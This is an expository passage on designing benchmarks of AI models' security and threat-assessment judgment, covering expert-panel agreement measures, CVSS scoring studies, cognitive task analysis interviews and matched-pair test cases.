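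These tools are moderately accurate. In a 2012 review, Seena Fazel and colleagues pooled 73 samples, with about 25,000 people, from studies of nine tools, some using fixed scoring and others structured judgment. Among people whom the violence tools rated as moderate or high risk, a median of 41% went on to commit violence. Among those rated low risk, 91% did not. A 2010 meta-analysis by Min Yang, Stephen Wong and Jeremy Coid also compared nine tools and found only small differences in accuracy, so structured judgment seems to be about as good as a formula here.

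It is less clear whether the assessor's final judgment adds anything to the list. In 2003, Kevin Douglas, James Ogloff and Stephen Hart reported on 100 forensic psychiatric patients who had returned to the community. The assessors' overall ratings improved on predictions from the item scores alone. This result supports using expert judgment, though the sample was small.

Violence was fairly common in these groups, and the figures would be much worse for a rare event. Suppose a tool identifies 90% of future attackers and wrongly flags 10% of everyone else. Among 10,000 letter writers, 10 of whom will attack, it flags 9 attackers and 999 harmless people, so fewer than 1% of its warnings are right. A threat assessment panel trying to predict attacks would have the same problem, which is a good reason to ask it what to do next (interview the writer, warn the target, or wait) instead of who will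 attack.

### Consistency as a test of skill

Organisers of a panel often have no outcomes against which to check its members' judgments. *Performance-based assessment of expertise* points out that a field with an answer key would have less need of experts. The psychologists David Weiss and James Shanteau proposed that a skilled judge should give different ratings to cases that differ and similar ratings to the same case on different occasions. Their Cochran-Weiss-Shanteau (CWS) index is a ratio based on these two qualities. According to *Criteria for performance evaluation*, the name also honours the statistician William Cochran, who had earlier used the same kind of ratio to compare response scales.

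CWS = variation between different cases ÷ variation on repeats of the same case

Suppose two analysts rate four alerts from 0 (harmless) to 100 (certain attack), and rate them again some weeks later.

| Alert | Analyst A | Analyst B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20, then 24 | 40, then 60 |
| 2 | 50, then 46 | 55, then 45 |
| 3 | 80, then 84 | 50, then 70 |
| 4 | 90, then 86 | 60, then 50 |

Analyst A's averages for the four alerts are 22, 48, 82 and 88, and her overall average is 60. The alert averages differ from 60 by −38, −12, 22 and 28, and the squares of these differences add up to 2,856. The mean square between cases is this sum multiplied by 2, because she rated each alert twice, and divided by 3, one less than the number of alerts, which gives 1,904.

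For the repeats, each of her eight ratings is 2 points from her average for that alert. The squares of these differences add up to 32, and dividing by 4 (one repeat for each of four alerts) gives a mean square of 8. Her index is 1,904 ÷ 8 = 238.

Analyst B's averages are 50, 50, 60 and 55, so he hardly distinguishes the alerts. His mean square between cases is 45.8. His ratings of the same alert differ by 10 or 20 points, so his mean square for the repeats is 125 and his index is 0.37. Someone who picked numbers at random would typically score around 1. Four alerts are too few for a precise estimate, but the gap between the two analysts is large enough to choose between them.

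The index doesn't measure whether analyst A is right. If she rated every alert by the length of the username, her repeat ratings would match perfectly and her index would be infinite. An analyst who rigidly follows rules also scores well, so a high score is not evidence of situational discretion.

The index also does not always pick out experienced people. In *Measuring expertise in weather-related aeronautical risk perception*, Pauley, O'Hare and Wiggins had qualified pilots, student pilots and geography students rate the risk in weather scenarios. In the first of their two studies, the three groups did not differ significantly on the index, and flight experience had no relationship with it. Either people do not learn to judge weather risk from a written scenario by flying, or the index does not detect what they do learn. The index is therefore more useful for excluding people like analyst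 B than for ranking those who remain.

A language model should be retested with an altered version of the alert that keeps the facts that matter but changes details such as the names, the order of the evidence and the wording. Many models can be set to give the same answer whenever they receive the same text, so a perfect score on identical alerts would not show that their judgment is consistent. If a model rates the login 30 when the travel record comes first and 75 when it comes last, it has the same problem as analyst B. People also need disguised repeats, or a long gap between ratings, because they may remember their earlier answers.

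### Agreement beyond chance

Two analysts can each be consistent and still disagree with each other. The obvious measure, the percentage of cases on which they agree, is misleading when one answer is much more common. Kappa corrects for this:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) ÷ (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the proportion of cases on which they agree, and pₑ is the proportion on which they would agree by chance, given how often each of them uses each answer.

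Suppose two analysts triage the same 100 alerts and each escalates 10. They both close 84, both escalate 4, and split on the other 12, so pₒ is 0.88. By chance they would both close 81% (0.9 × 0.9) and both escalate 1% (0.1 × 0.1), so pₑ is 0.82. Kappa is 0.06 ÷ 0.18, or 0.33. Most of the 88% agreement comes from alerts they both closed. Of the 16 alerts that at least one analyst escalated, both escalated only 4.

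Ordinary kappa treats a disagreement between high and critical as equal to one between low and critical. Weighted kappa, and related measures such as Krippendorff's alpha and Gwet's AC2, can give partial credit when ratings are close. These measures rely on different assumptions about how often experts would agree by chance, so it is safest to publish the full table of answers as well.

### How far people agree on severity

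People scoring flaws with CVSS should agree easily, because they all answer the same fixed questions and have the same published guidance. *Shedding Light on CVSS Scoring Inconsistencies* (Wunder, Kurtz and colleagues, 2023) tested this with 196 people who used CVSS at work and had an average of 6.5 years' experience with it. Each person scored four of eight flaws. The study used common types of flaw and concentrated on questions that experienced scorers had said caused arguments, so the results probably overstate disagreement on CVSS as a whole. It measured agreement with Finn's coefficient, which is 0 when answers are as scattered as random ones and 1 when everybody agrees.

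| Question | Most common answer | Share | Finn's coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where can the attack on Google Chrome come from? | The network | about 70% | 0.33 |
| Where can the attack on Adobe Acrobat come from? | The local machine | about 60% | 0.21 |
| Does reflected cross-site scripting need a user to act? | Yes | 76% | 0.25 |
| Does stored cross-site scripting need a user to act? | Yes | 58% | 0.02 |
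| Does the damage spread beyond the flawed component? (five flaws) | No | about 60% | 0.04 to 0.08 |

Cross-site scripting lets an attacker run code in the browser of someone who visits a website. In the reflected type, the victim must click a link the attacker prepared. In the stored type, the code is stored on the page and runs when anyone opens it. The participants disagreed about whether merely opening a page counts as a user action. In the official examples, it does.

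On the last question in the table, the majority was wrong about both cross-site scripting flaws according to the official examples, so a panel vote would have put the wrong answer into the test. Where written guidance settles a question, the reference answer should come from it, and the experts' time is better spent on cases it leaves open.

Nine months later, 59 of the participants scored four flaws, two of which they had scored before. Wunder and colleagues report that 68% of them changed at least one severity rating. Of the 118 repeated ratings, 51 (43%) changed. Since 27 went up and 24 went down, the scorers were inconsistent rather than stricter or more lenient as a group.

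Neither years of using CVSS nor the official training course affected how well people scored. Those who looked at the documentation while scoring did better, as did those who correctly answered questions about its finer points. About 30% had never read the documentation. An earlier study by Allodi and colleagues found that accuracy rose with experience, so the evidence is mixed, but years in the job are a poor way to choose a panel.

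The US National Vulnerability Database (NVD) scores flaws, and so do many of the organisations that register them, including software companies. *The Cathedral and the Bazaar of Software Vulnerabilities* (Zhang, Massacci and Zhang, 2026) compares the scores for about 44,000 flaws that both the NVD and the registering organisation had scored up to January 2025. For 73% of the organisations, the typical flaw had at least one CVSS answer that differed from the NVD's.

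The researchers then asked the NVD, six of the organisations and seven other experts why the scores differed. Some differences were clerical errors, and others came from vague descriptions or from information that only the manufacturer had. But some differences were correct. For example, one version of Linux may switch on a protection by default that another leaves off. The same flaw is then less dangerous in the first version, and an average of the two scores would be wrong for both.

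Analysts who have carried out an attack can also disagree with the majority. For a flaw in runC, a program that runs software in isolated containers, the NVD, Red Hat and Canonical rated the privileges an attacker needed as "none", and SUSE rated them "low". Two analysts who had carried out the attack rated them "high", because it had required full control inside the container.

Zhang and colleagues found much closer agreement from February 2025 to March 2026. The share of organisations that typically differed from the NVD fell from 48% to 16%. Longer descriptions may have helped. But the measure counts a flaw as agreed when only the organisation has scored it, so it would also improve if the NVD scored fewer flaws, and the true gain may be smaller.

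A tighter procedure can produce high agreement. In *Beyond the Mandate* (2026), eight people from universities and industry assessed 25 threats to a system that lets AI agents make payments. They answered 11 CVSS questions and rated ten further factors, and the researchers calculated severity bands from their answers. Two raters' answers produced the same band 92.3% of the time. This figure isn't corrected for chance, so it would be high anyway if most threats fell into one band. Different answers can also produce the same band.

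Scores can also disagree because they measure different things, rather than because of poor judgment. *Conflicting Scores, Confusing Signals* (2025) compared CVSS with other scoring systems and found kappas between −0.01 and 0.01. One of these systems, EPSS, estimates the probability that attackers will soon use a flaw, which CVSS base scores don't measure. A panel will disagree in the same way if half its members rate potential damage and the other half rate how urgent the repair is.

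### How security professionals judge risk

Researchers at Delft University of Technology have studied broader judgments in both physical and computer security. In *Security risk assessment* (2024), de Wit reports that professionals with comparable expertise gave widely different estimates of likelihood after reading identical facts about real cases. The professionals said they had detailed information for only about half of their assessments, but they were confident in most of them, and confidence seemed to grow with experience. More detail about a case also raised their estimates, though logically it should lower them, since a break-in by a former employee on a holiday weekend can't be more likely than a break-in of any kind.

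What professionals consider important depends on how they are asked. De Wit, Pieters and van Gelder (2021), in *Individual preferences in security risk decision making*, first asked respondents to write down the criteria they use when assessing a risk. Of the 95 who gave usable answers, 87% mentioned some kind of impact, but only 43% mentioned likelihood and 24% mentioned employee safety. When respondents then picked their ten most important criteria from a list of 28, about three-quarters included employee safety.

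The respondents probably cared about safety all along but had not thought of it, which is a reason to give panellists a structured list before they judge, as the HCR-20 does. But the list can also shape their answers. Likelihood made the top ten of 34% of respondents, which the researchers regard as further evidence that professionals neglect it. Yet ten criteria picked at random from the 28 would include likelihood 36% of the time, and 23 of the other items were about impact, so the result may partly reflect the makeup of the list.

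Hagenaars (2019), in *An empirical study into how cyber security professionals deal with uncertainty*, interviewed 15 professionals about their risk assessments. They tended to stay close to values they had been given and to reason from big incidents they remembered well. Panellists are therefore likely to move towards a vendor's severity rating, or the model's answer, if they see it before giving their own. Agreement caused by seeing the model's answer would then count in the model's favour.

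### What a score against the panel can mean

Disagreement within the panel limits what any model can score, and it can make a model look better than the experts even when its judgment is not. Practitioners split about 70 to 30 on the Chrome question, for example. If the reference answer comes from one practitioner chosen at random, the highest expected score is 70%, which a model gets by always giving the majority answer. A second practitioner chosen at random would match the first 58% of the time (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3), 12 points less than the model.

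If the panel's majority supplies the reference, the same model scores 100% and the average practitioner 70%. Someone could report this as superhuman judgment, even though the model would repeat the majority's mistake about the scope of every cross-site scripting flaw.

Inconsistency in an expert's numerical ratings also limits how closely a model can match them. Suppose an expert's ratings correlate at 0.64 with her own ratings of the same cases a month later. Even a model that captured her underlying judgment perfectly would be expected to correlate with either set at only 0.8, the square root of 0.64, because the rest of the variation in her ratings is noise. A model that reaches 0.78 therefore has almost no room to improve on that test.

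A useful report gives the model's agreement with each panellist next to the panellists' agreement with one another, separately for each type of case. If experts reach a kappa of 0.7 with one another on routine alerts and the model reaches 0.4 with them, the model is missing something they share. If both figures are 0.3, the model disagrees with the experts about as much as they disagree among themselves, and readers can infer little about whether any of them is right.

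### Who should sit on the panel

Job titles, years of service and confidence are weak evidence of skill. The best candidates do the task regularly and find out what happened afterwards, such as triage analysts who also investigate confirmed breaches and can see which early alerts somebody closed. Colleagues' opinions also help. Klein and other researchers who study experts at work often look for the person whose colleagues say a fire would not have spread so far if she had been in charge.

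Expertise is fractionated, so one panel shouldn't judge everything. To judge how severe a flaw on a payment server is, a panel needs people who know how attackers would use the flaw and people who know what the company would lose if payments stopped. Each group should answer only the part it knows about. If the test depends on facts about the organisation, the case must include them unless the panel already knows the organisation.

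Candidates can then take a short trial that includes some cases with known outcomes and some disguised repeats. The known outcomes would identify anyone who is consistently wrong, and the repeats would identify analyst B. The organisers should not drop people merely for disagreeing with the majority, because the two analysts who had run the runC attack would have been dropped first.

The size of the panel also matters. If ten panellists split 7 to 3, the share of all similar practitioners who would side with the panel's majority could plausibly be anywhere from about 40% to 90%. A panel of ten can show that a case is contentious, but it is too small to measure how contentious.

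Panellists should answer alone before discussing the case, without seeing the model's answer, and note any missing fact that would have changed their decision. If several wanted to know whether the account could reach the backups, for example, the organisers should add that fact to the case and ask again before counting votes.

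## Drawing out what experts cannot readily say

A panel of good analysts can decide what to do about the 3 a.m. login, but the test writer also needs to know which facts led to that decision. When asked what they look for, experts often describe the official procedure, which the test writer can already read.

*Protocols for Cognitive Task Analysis* (Hoffman, 2005) gives an example of a very useful rule that no official manual would have included. A weather forecaster predicted when fog would lift by counting how many floors she could see of the buildings in the city centre. If the tenth floor was still hidden at 10 a.m., pilots would not take off until after lunch.

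Cognitive task analysis is a family of interview and observation methods for finding out how experts notice, interpret and decide. Brown, Power and Gore (2024), in *Cognitive Task Analysis*, divide it into three phases: drawing out the knowledge, analysing it, and presenting it so others can use it. For a security test, a useful final product is a table of decisions and the cues behind them.

### Going through one incident several times

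The best-established method is the critical decision method, which Klein and his colleagues developed. Militello (2026) explains in *The Design, Development, and Application of Cognitive Task Analysis Methods* that the interviewer spends up to two hours on one incident the expert handled, because people give more accurate detail about something they lived through. The interviewer reads the manuals beforehand to avoid asking about basics. Hoffman, who studied experts in reading aerial photographs, points out that asking them what limestone is would have wasted their time.

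The interviewer goes through the incident several times and asks for something different each time. In this invented example, the expert is a senior analyst at a hospital.

1. **Choose a hard incident.** The interviewer asks for a case in which the analyst made the decisions and her experience mattered. She picks a Friday when an intruder used the hospital's backup account.
2. **Build the timeline.** She tells the story, and the interviewer writes down each event with its time and reads the list back for her to correct. At first she says that she saw the alert and disabled the account. The corrected timeline shows 20 minutes between the two, during which she checked several other things.
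3. **Find the decision points.** These are the moments when she could have acted differently or when her understanding changed. She may not think of them as decisions, just as Klein's fire officers did not.
4. **Probe each point.** The interviewer asks what she noticed (cues), what she thought would happen next (expectations), what she was trying to protect (goals) and what else she could have done (options). Hoffman's list of questions also asks whether the expert had to modify any written guidance, which is a direct way to find situational discretion.
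5. **Ask what a novice would have missed.** The interviewer also changes some facts, for example by asking what she would have done if the machine had been in a training room.

The questions have to stay open. "Did the location worry you?" gives her a cue that she may not have used.

### From the interview to a test question

Her account might go like this. At 4.40 p.m., she received an alert that the backup account had logged in to a file server. That account causes false alarms most nights, so she nearly closed the alert. But the login came from a workstation in radiology, and backups always start from the backup server. A strange program was running on the workstation. She ignored it for the moment and looked up where else the account had logged in, because the account could read every file server in the hospital.

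The procedure required her to disconnect the workstation. She knew emergency doctors were viewing scans on it, so at 5 p.m. she disabled the backup account and asked a colleague to find the doctors another screen before disconnecting anything. A few minutes later she noticed that the workstation's hourly antivirus report hadn't arrived and called the incident team.

| Decision | Cue | Why it mattered | Likely novice error | Test question |
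|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the alert open | The login came from radiology | The account never works from there | Close it as the usual false alarm | Does the model close the alert if the login comes from the backup server, but not if it comes from radiology? |
| Trace the account first | It could read every file server | The intruder might already be elsewhere | Spend an hour studying the program | If the model can run only two searches, which does it choose? |
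| Disable the account but leave the workstation on | Doctors were viewing scans on it | Disconnecting it could harm patients, while disabling the account would cost one night's backup | Disconnect it at once, as the procedure says | Does the model disconnect it if it is in an empty training room? |
| Call the incident team | The 5 p.m. antivirus report was missing | Someone might have switched off the protection | Notice nothing, because no alert appeared | Does the model find the gap without a hint? |

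The test writer could turn the third row into a case by giving the model the alert, the written procedure and a list of what each machine is for, then asking what it would do in the next ten minutes. The analyst's choice should not automatically become the reference answer, because others on the panel might think it too dangerous to leave the workstation connected. A full test would need many cases, varied so that no fixed rule solves them all.

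The table has some weaknesses. The novice errors are the expert's guesses, so the test writer should also give the case to a few junior analysts. The expert also knows how the incident ended, which can make a cue seem more obvious in memory than it was on the day. The test writer should therefore use the timeline to help limit the case to what the expert could have known at each point. Experts tend to choose incidents that went well, so the interviewer should also ask for an alert that they wrongly closed.

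### Other ways to reach the same knowledge

Critical decision interviews take practice to conduct. The US Navy wanted a method its own instructors could use, so Militello led a two-and-a-half-year project that produced applied cognitive task analysis, which has three tools. For a task diagram, the expert divides the job into three to six steps and marks those that need difficult thinking, usually in 20 minutes or less. In a knowledge audit, the expert gives short examples of skill, such as a time when the equipment's readings conflicted with the expert's judgment. In a simulation interview, the expert works through a prepared incident and then answers questions about it.

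The simulation interview is particularly useful for building a test because every expert responds to the same facts, but they can only use the cues the author thought to include.

To evaluate the tools, Militello recruited 23 graduate students with no experience of such interviews. After a six-hour workshop, 12 interviewed firefighters and 11 interviewed Navy electronic warfare technicians. The results suggested the students could draw out relevant and accurate material about the thinking each job involves. Specialists rated the material, but they could not check whether it matched what a particular expert had thought.

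An expert can also think aloud while working on a case. This avoids hindsight, because the expert doesn't yet know how the case ends, but an expert who recognizes the situation quickly may have little to say.

Observation doesn't depend on what experts say. *Measuring Expert and Novice Performance within Computer Security Incident Response Teams*, by Silva, Emmanuel and colleagues at Sandia National Laboratories, describes tracking the eyes of student volunteers as they answered ten questions about screenshots from security tools. The students took about three times as long as the expert reference to find the relevant part of the screen. This figure is very rough because the reference was a search path that one expert had laid out, not a recording of an expert at work.

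*Exploring Cognition and Proficiency in Cybersecurity Incident Response* (Schuster, Fausett and colleagues, 2024) describes another option, in which experts watch a recording of a novice investigating an incident and criticise the investigation. The experts don't need to operate the software, so people who use different tools can all take part.

| Method | What it yields | Main cost | What it misses |
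|---|---|---|---|
| Critical decision method | Cues and reasons from a real, difficult case | Up to two hours per incident and a practised interviewer | Anything the expert has forgotten or reinterpreted |
| Applied cognitive task analysis | Many short examples, or answers to a shared case | A short course for interviewers and a prepared case | Some of the depth of a real incident |
| Thinking aloud | Thoughts in order, before the outcome is known | Transcribing and coding each session | Recognition too quick to put into words |
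| Observation | What people do and where they look | Access to live work or recording equipment | Their reasons |
| Criticising a novice | Mistakes that experts notice | Making one recording, which many experts can use | How the expert would have started |

Schuster and colleagues cite an aviation estimate that four hours of data collection can cost $2,400 to $16,400. Security experts are also scarce, and employers are reluctant to let outsiders watch. A reasonable compromise would be to interview a few experts in depth, prepare a case from what they say, and use it with the rest of the panel.

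### What these methods found in security

*Achieving cyber defense situational awareness* (D'Amico, Whitley and colleagues, 2005) is the largest of the interview studies on computer security. It is based on interviews with and observation of 41 analysts who defended networks at seven organisations in the US Department of Defense and in industry. Its tables list the analysts' goals, decisions, required knowledge and obstacles, which is close to what a test writer needs. Tools have changed a great deal since 2005, so the list of obstacles in particular needs checking with current analysts.

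The study by Schuster and colleagues is much smaller. They spent about three hours in late 2019 interviewing one investigator at a networking company with more than 50,000 employees. The investigator had 16 years of experience in cybersecurity, and managers had picked this person as one of the most proficient on the team. Four people took notes because confidentiality ruled out a recording.

The investigator described the job as working out what had already happened: "We are not prevention. We are murder investigators." Most records, like security camera footage of someone walking past, mean little alone and may matter only in combination with others. Investigators also have to judge when to stop. They could spend a year taking apart a malicious program for no benefit, so it matters whether the affected laptop belongs to an ordinary employee or the chief financial officer. The researchers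 infer that novices may try to investigate everything. This suggests a good test question, but one interview can't show how common the mistake is.

The same interview suggests findings may not transfer between organisations. Robert Gutzwiller and colleagues had earlier interviewed seven US Navy analysts and divided the knowledge those analysts needed into the network, the world (such as new kinds of attack) and the team. The company investigator thought knowledge of the team might matter less. The investigator also found "network" too narrow, because encryption now hides so much traffic that investigators need records from individual machines.

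Kersten, Mulders and colleagues (2023) worked with a commercial security operations centre, a team that watches an organisation's systems for attacks, to develop a four-stage process for analysing threats. They report that first-line analysts rely mainly on tacit knowledge and that their analyses can differ greatly. A table from one interview may therefore describe only one person's habits, so the test writer should look for cues that several good analysts mention independently.

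The US Army's research on spotting physical threats went further towards building a test. *Determining the Requisite Components of Visual Threat Detection to Improve Operational Performance* (Zimmerman, Mueller and colleagues, 2014) drew on interviews and questionnaires from about 80 soldiers, almost all of whom had been deployed. The soldiers named visible cues such as wires and disturbed earth, but also absences. For example, a patrol should be on guard if children were not outside at an hour when they usually would be.

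The soldiers also described how one cue could change the meaning of another. Three of the four soldiers in the last round of interviews chose to discuss a photo of a checkpoint. One worried about a man who seemed to be arguing and whose hands he could not see. Another shared this concern but thought the man might not be so dangerous because the guards beside him were standing at ease. A test that always scored hidden hands as a threat would not account for the guards' posture.

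One of the researchers also rode with three Baltimore police officers for about five hours each. The officer with two years' experience responded to many possible threats, while the two with nine and ten years were much more selective. One of the experienced officers first followed his gut feeling, then looked for information to confirm or contradict it. Three officers are too few to separate experience from personality, but the pattern fits the investigator's remarks about knowing what to leave alone.

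Zimmerman and colleagues used the interviews to design computer exercises in searching for, ranking and explaining threats. Bad weather kept many soldiers away from the trial, and the team did not report the exercise results. The study therefore shows how to turn interviews into test material, but not whether that material separates experts from novices.

### Do experts know how they decide?

All the interview methods depend on experts describing their own thinking accurately. Militello cites some encouraging evidence. In one study, people described the same incidents in the same way three and five months after the first interview. In another, nurses judged the findings from interviews with other nurses to be accurate, useful and specific. Those findings also included skills that existing training materials lacked.

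This shows that the accounts are stable and convincing to colleagues. But an expert can repeat the same mistaken explanation for months, and her colleagues may believe it because they learned the job the same way.

In a threat detection study by Zimmerman and colleagues, 25 soldiers marked threats on ten maps and photos and rated how likely and how severe each one was. The two ratings were identical for 574 of the 709 marks (81%). The researchers suggest that the soldiers may have been unable to separate likelihood from severity, or may have used severity in place of likelihood because attacks were so rare. A test writer who relied on the likelihood ratings could therefore end up measuring how severe an attack would be.

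*Activity-Based Target Acquisition Methods for Use in Urban Environments* describes interviews with 40 threat-detection experts about body language and other nonverbal cues. A new group of 14 experts then judged scenarios, and in one format they were 61% accurate. If half of those scenarios were threats, guessing would have scored 50%. The scenarios may have left out things experts use in real life, but the result is a reason to test the cues experts name before building a benchmark on them.

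The simplest check is to change the cue and see whether the decision changes. If the hospital analyst says the login's location was decisive, then some weeks later the interviewer can give her a disguised version of the case in which the login comes from the backup server. If she still keeps the alert open, something else in the case was enough to worry her. With her decisions on many cases, a statistical model can estimate how much weight she gives each cue.

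### Inferring the guidance from behaviour

Another approach is to have a language model study what experts do and write the guidance itself. *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves* (Cho, Funk and colleagues, 2026) tested this in maths tutoring rather than security, directly comparing guidance based on expert interviews with guidance based on expert behaviour.

The study used 700 real conversations between tutors and children in the first five years of school. Each ended with a mistake by the child, a novice tutor's reply, and the reply an expert teacher would have given. In earlier research, Rose Wang and colleagues had interviewed four expert tutors using cognitive task analysis and produced a guide with three steps: identifying the type of error, choosing a strategy, and deciding what the strategy is for. Each step had a list of options.

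Cho and colleagues gave 320 of the conversations to OpenAI's GPT-4o and asked it to extract the experts' thinking process. It produced a guide with eight steps, including acknowledging the child's effort, asking probing questions and encouraging another attempt. For comparison, GPT-4o wrote a second guide without seeing any conversations, and a third from the conversations but limited to three steps.

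The researchers then recruited people with no experience of tutoring maths. Each participant saw one of the four guides or none, studied three example conversations, and replied to five mistakes by children. GPT-4o rated the replies from 0 to 10 for usefulness and for caring. The gap in the table is the expert's average score minus the novice's on the same conversations, so a negative number means the novices scored higher.

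| Guidance | Novices | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99 | 0.84 |
| Model, without conversations | 85 | 0.48 |
| Model, from conversations, three steps | 94 | 0.46 |
| Interviews with experts, three steps | 87 | 0.43 |
| Model, from conversations, no limit on steps | 91 | −0.09 |

The unrestricted guide from the conversations reduced the gap by 0.52 points more than the guide from the interviews (p < 0.01) and by 0.93 points more than no guidance (p < 0.0001). Novices who used it scored about the same as the experts, but the 95% confidence interval (−0.78 to 0.61) is too wide to establish that they were equally good.

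Most of the advantage over the interview guide was in caring (0.82 points). The remaining 0.2 points or so were in usefulness, a difference that is not statistically significant. About 60% of replies from people with the unrestricted guide began with something like "Good try", compared with about 40% of replies from people whose guide came from the model without conversations.

When GPT-4o wrote the replies itself, the unrestricted guide again beat the interview guide, by 0.25 points on an average that also included how human the reply sounded. General tips from a college web page on correcting students did about as well overall as the unrestricted guide. But on usefulness alone, the unrestricted guide beat two sets of general tips by 0.40 and 0.60 points, so the conversations seem to have added something specific to maths.

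Cho and colleagues see the results as support for Polanyi's view that people know more than they can tell. That is possible, but the form of the guide also matters. When the model had to fit its findings from the same conversations into three steps, novices did no better with its guide than with the one from the interviews. The experts might have produced a more useful guide if asked for eight concrete instructions instead of a set of menus.

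The scoring is another difficulty. Eight experienced tutors rated a sample of 40 replies, and GPT-4o's ranking correlated with theirs at 0.79 for caring but only 0.54 for usefulness. The main pattern also appeared when a model from another company scored the replies, but nobody measured whether the children learned more.

### What would have to hold in security

The result would carry over only if the records contained what the expert saw. A tutoring conversation contains most of what the tutor responded to. But an analyst who closes an alert because they heard about the database move over lunch may record only "closed, harmless". A model might learn from such records to close every alert about that account.

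The experts' decisions would also need to be good, which is hard to confirm when wrongly closed alerts go unnoticed. The records would need to include enough real attacks, but if one alert in a hundred is an intrusion, a random sample of 320 would contain about three. The scoring would have to depend on whether the decision was right, because a polite explanation for closing the wrong alert doesn't help.

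A security version of the experiment could give each junior analyst a guide based on interviews, a guide that a model inferred from past cases, or a general checklist of the same length. The analysts would then judge new alerts with known outcomes. Researchers could also use each of the two expert-based guides to improve the other. If the model infers that the hospital's analysts almost never close an alert when an antivirus report is missing, the interviewer can ask them about it, even if none had mentioned it.

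## Writing cases that a fixed rule cannot solve

The hospital analyst kept an alert open because the login came from radiology instead of the backup server. Interviews produce many cues like this, and the test writer has to turn them into cases that a model can't solve by applying a rule it has already learned. The main method is to write matched pairs. The two cases in a pair are alike on every checklist item but differ in one local fact that reverses the experts' answer. The tester presents each case in a separate session and gives the model credit only if it answers both correctly.

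### Why pairs are harder to pass

Suppose each pair in a test has one alert that should be closed and one that should be escalated. A rule based only on the checklist gives both alerts the same answer, so it gets exactly half of the alerts right but none of the pairs. Tossing a coin for each alert also gets about half of them right, but it gets both alerts in a pair right about a quarter of the time (0.5 × 0.5).

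| Strategy | Single cases right | Pairs right |
|---|---|---|
| Close every alert | 50% | 0% |
| Escalate every alert | 50% | 0% |
| Toss a coin | 50% | 25% |
| Use the local fact in 60 of the 100 pairs, and escalate both alerts in the rest | 80% | 60% |

With three possible answers, such as close, escalate and ask for more information, random guessing gets only one pair in nine right.

Software security already has tests of this kind. In *A Function-Level Vulnerability Score Measures Flag Rate More Than the Model*, Cichoń and Dmitruk (2026) gave models a piece of code with a security flaw and, separately, the same code after programmers had repaired it. The models had to flag the first version and clear the second. On 1,000 pairs, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 had the highest F1 score of seven leading models, 0.67. F1 combines the share of flaws a model finds with the share of its warnings that are right.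 But a rule that flags everything gets the same score. GPT-5.2 flagged both versions in 82% of pairs and judged both correctly in only 11%.

GPT-5.2 judged both versions of the code correctly in about 11% of pairs, below the 25% expected from random guessing. But it got only 2% of pairs exactly backwards, while guessing would get 25% backwards. Subtracting the backwards pairs from the correct ones gives 9 points for GPT-5.2 and 0 for guessing, so the model was responding to the repair, though only slightly. Some of the pairs may be impossible to solve, because some code is dangerous only in combination with code elsewhere in the program. Cichoń and Dmitruk did not measure how well people do on these pairs.

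A model can also respond to the deciding fact but give it too little weight. *DecisionPivot* (Zhuang, Lei and colleagues, 2026) tested models that choose among fixed options and give each a probability. In one pair of cases, a product had to cost less than 500.84 Swedish kronor including shipping, and the total was 500.83 in one case and 500.85 in the other. The model Perplexity Decider gave them 86% and 84% probabilities of meeting the limit, so it ranked them correctly but accepted both. Across 2,400 yes-or-no pairs, it ranked 92.3% correctly but answered both cases correctly in 74.1%. Test writers who collect probabilities as well as decisions can therefore tell whether a model missed the deciding fact or gave it too little weight.

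### Two pairs written out

*From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (2026) calls an alert a "benign trigger" when the software correctly detects a suspicious pattern but the activity is legitimate in that organisation. Benign triggers are good material for pairs because the same activity would be alarming in slightly different circumstances. The triage instructions in *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (2026) list common examples, including nightly backups, travel, new service launches and on-call engineers who use emergency access during an incident.

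The first pair concerns emergency access. Both versions contain these facts:

At 2.10 a.m. on Sunday, a software engineer used emergency access, which skips the usual approval, to open the card payments database. She is on call for all the company's systems. She used her company laptop and passed multi-factor authentication. An incident ticket has been open since 1.52 a.m. She has read the records of 40 customers. Should the analyst close the alert or escalate it?

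| | Version A | Version B |
|---|---|---|
| What the ticket reports | Card payments are failing for some customers | The careers page is failing for some visitors |
| Expected answer | Close | Escalate |

A checklist would cover the laptop, the authentication, the rota and whether an incident is open, and the answers are the same in both versions of the case. But in one version the incident is a broken careers page, so the engineer has no reason to read payment records.

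The second pair is a threat assessment:

A man has sent a member of parliament four angry letters in six weeks about the closure of his brother's day centre. He has no criminal record and has made no explicit threat. His latest letter ends, "I'll see you on Thursday at six, and this time you'll listen." What should her office do today?

| | Version A | Version B |
|---|---|---|
| Her plans for Thursday at six | A meeting for constituents, which her website advertises | Her daughter's swimming lesson, which she has never mentioned in public |
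| Expected answer | Reply to him and tell the staff at the meeting | Call the police |

The number of letters, their tone, the man's record and the mention of a specific time are the same in both versions. In version B, however, he may have been following her. As in other cases about rare attacks, the question is what to do next rather than whether he will attack.

These answers are only the writer's expectations until an expert panel has judged the cases. Panellists shouldn't see both versions together, since the comparison would point them to the deciding fact. Each half of the panel can judge one version, or everyone can judge both some weeks apart. If the panel's answer doesn't reverse between the two versions, the writer has to repair the pair or drop it.

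### Keeping new rules out

A new rule can solve a single pair. For example, "Close the alert if the ticket is about payments" gets both versions of the engineer's case right. The writer needs a second pair in which both tickets report failing payments, but in one version the payment monitor shows that every payment has gone through normally. The rule closes both of these alerts, so across the two pairs it gets three of four cases right but only one of two pairs. Each cue that matters in the test should mislead in some cases. Calculating a simple-rule baseline for pairs as well as single cases will reveal some rules the writer overlooked.

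The case also shouldn't contain the rule that decides it. Chen, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained small models to make security decisions in *SecJev*. On six tasks where the question included the policy to apply, one model averaged 99.87%. It was right on all 540 test questions about how to handle a login under a stated policy. If the engineer's case included the instruction "escalate when the incident doesn't explain the access", it would mostly test whether the model can follow that instruction. The list of benign triggers in *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* is sensible guidance for a working system, but including it in a test would show the model which innocent explanations to look for.

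Length can also reveal the answer. In Cichoń and Dmitruk's collection, the repaired code was longer in 87.5% of pairs, because repairs usually add code. The two versions of a security case should be about equally long, and the version that needs escalation shouldn't always have more technical detail.

### Releasing information in stages

Evidence about a real flaw seldom arrives all at once, so a case can present it in stages. It might start with a flaw that lets anyone on the company's network take over a program that converts documents. The model rates the severity, then rates it again after it is told that the program accepts files from the public. Finally, it is told that the flaw affects only a feature the company has switched off, and it rates the severity a third time. The rating should go up and then down, and a model that doesn't revise its earlier rating will get the last step wrong.

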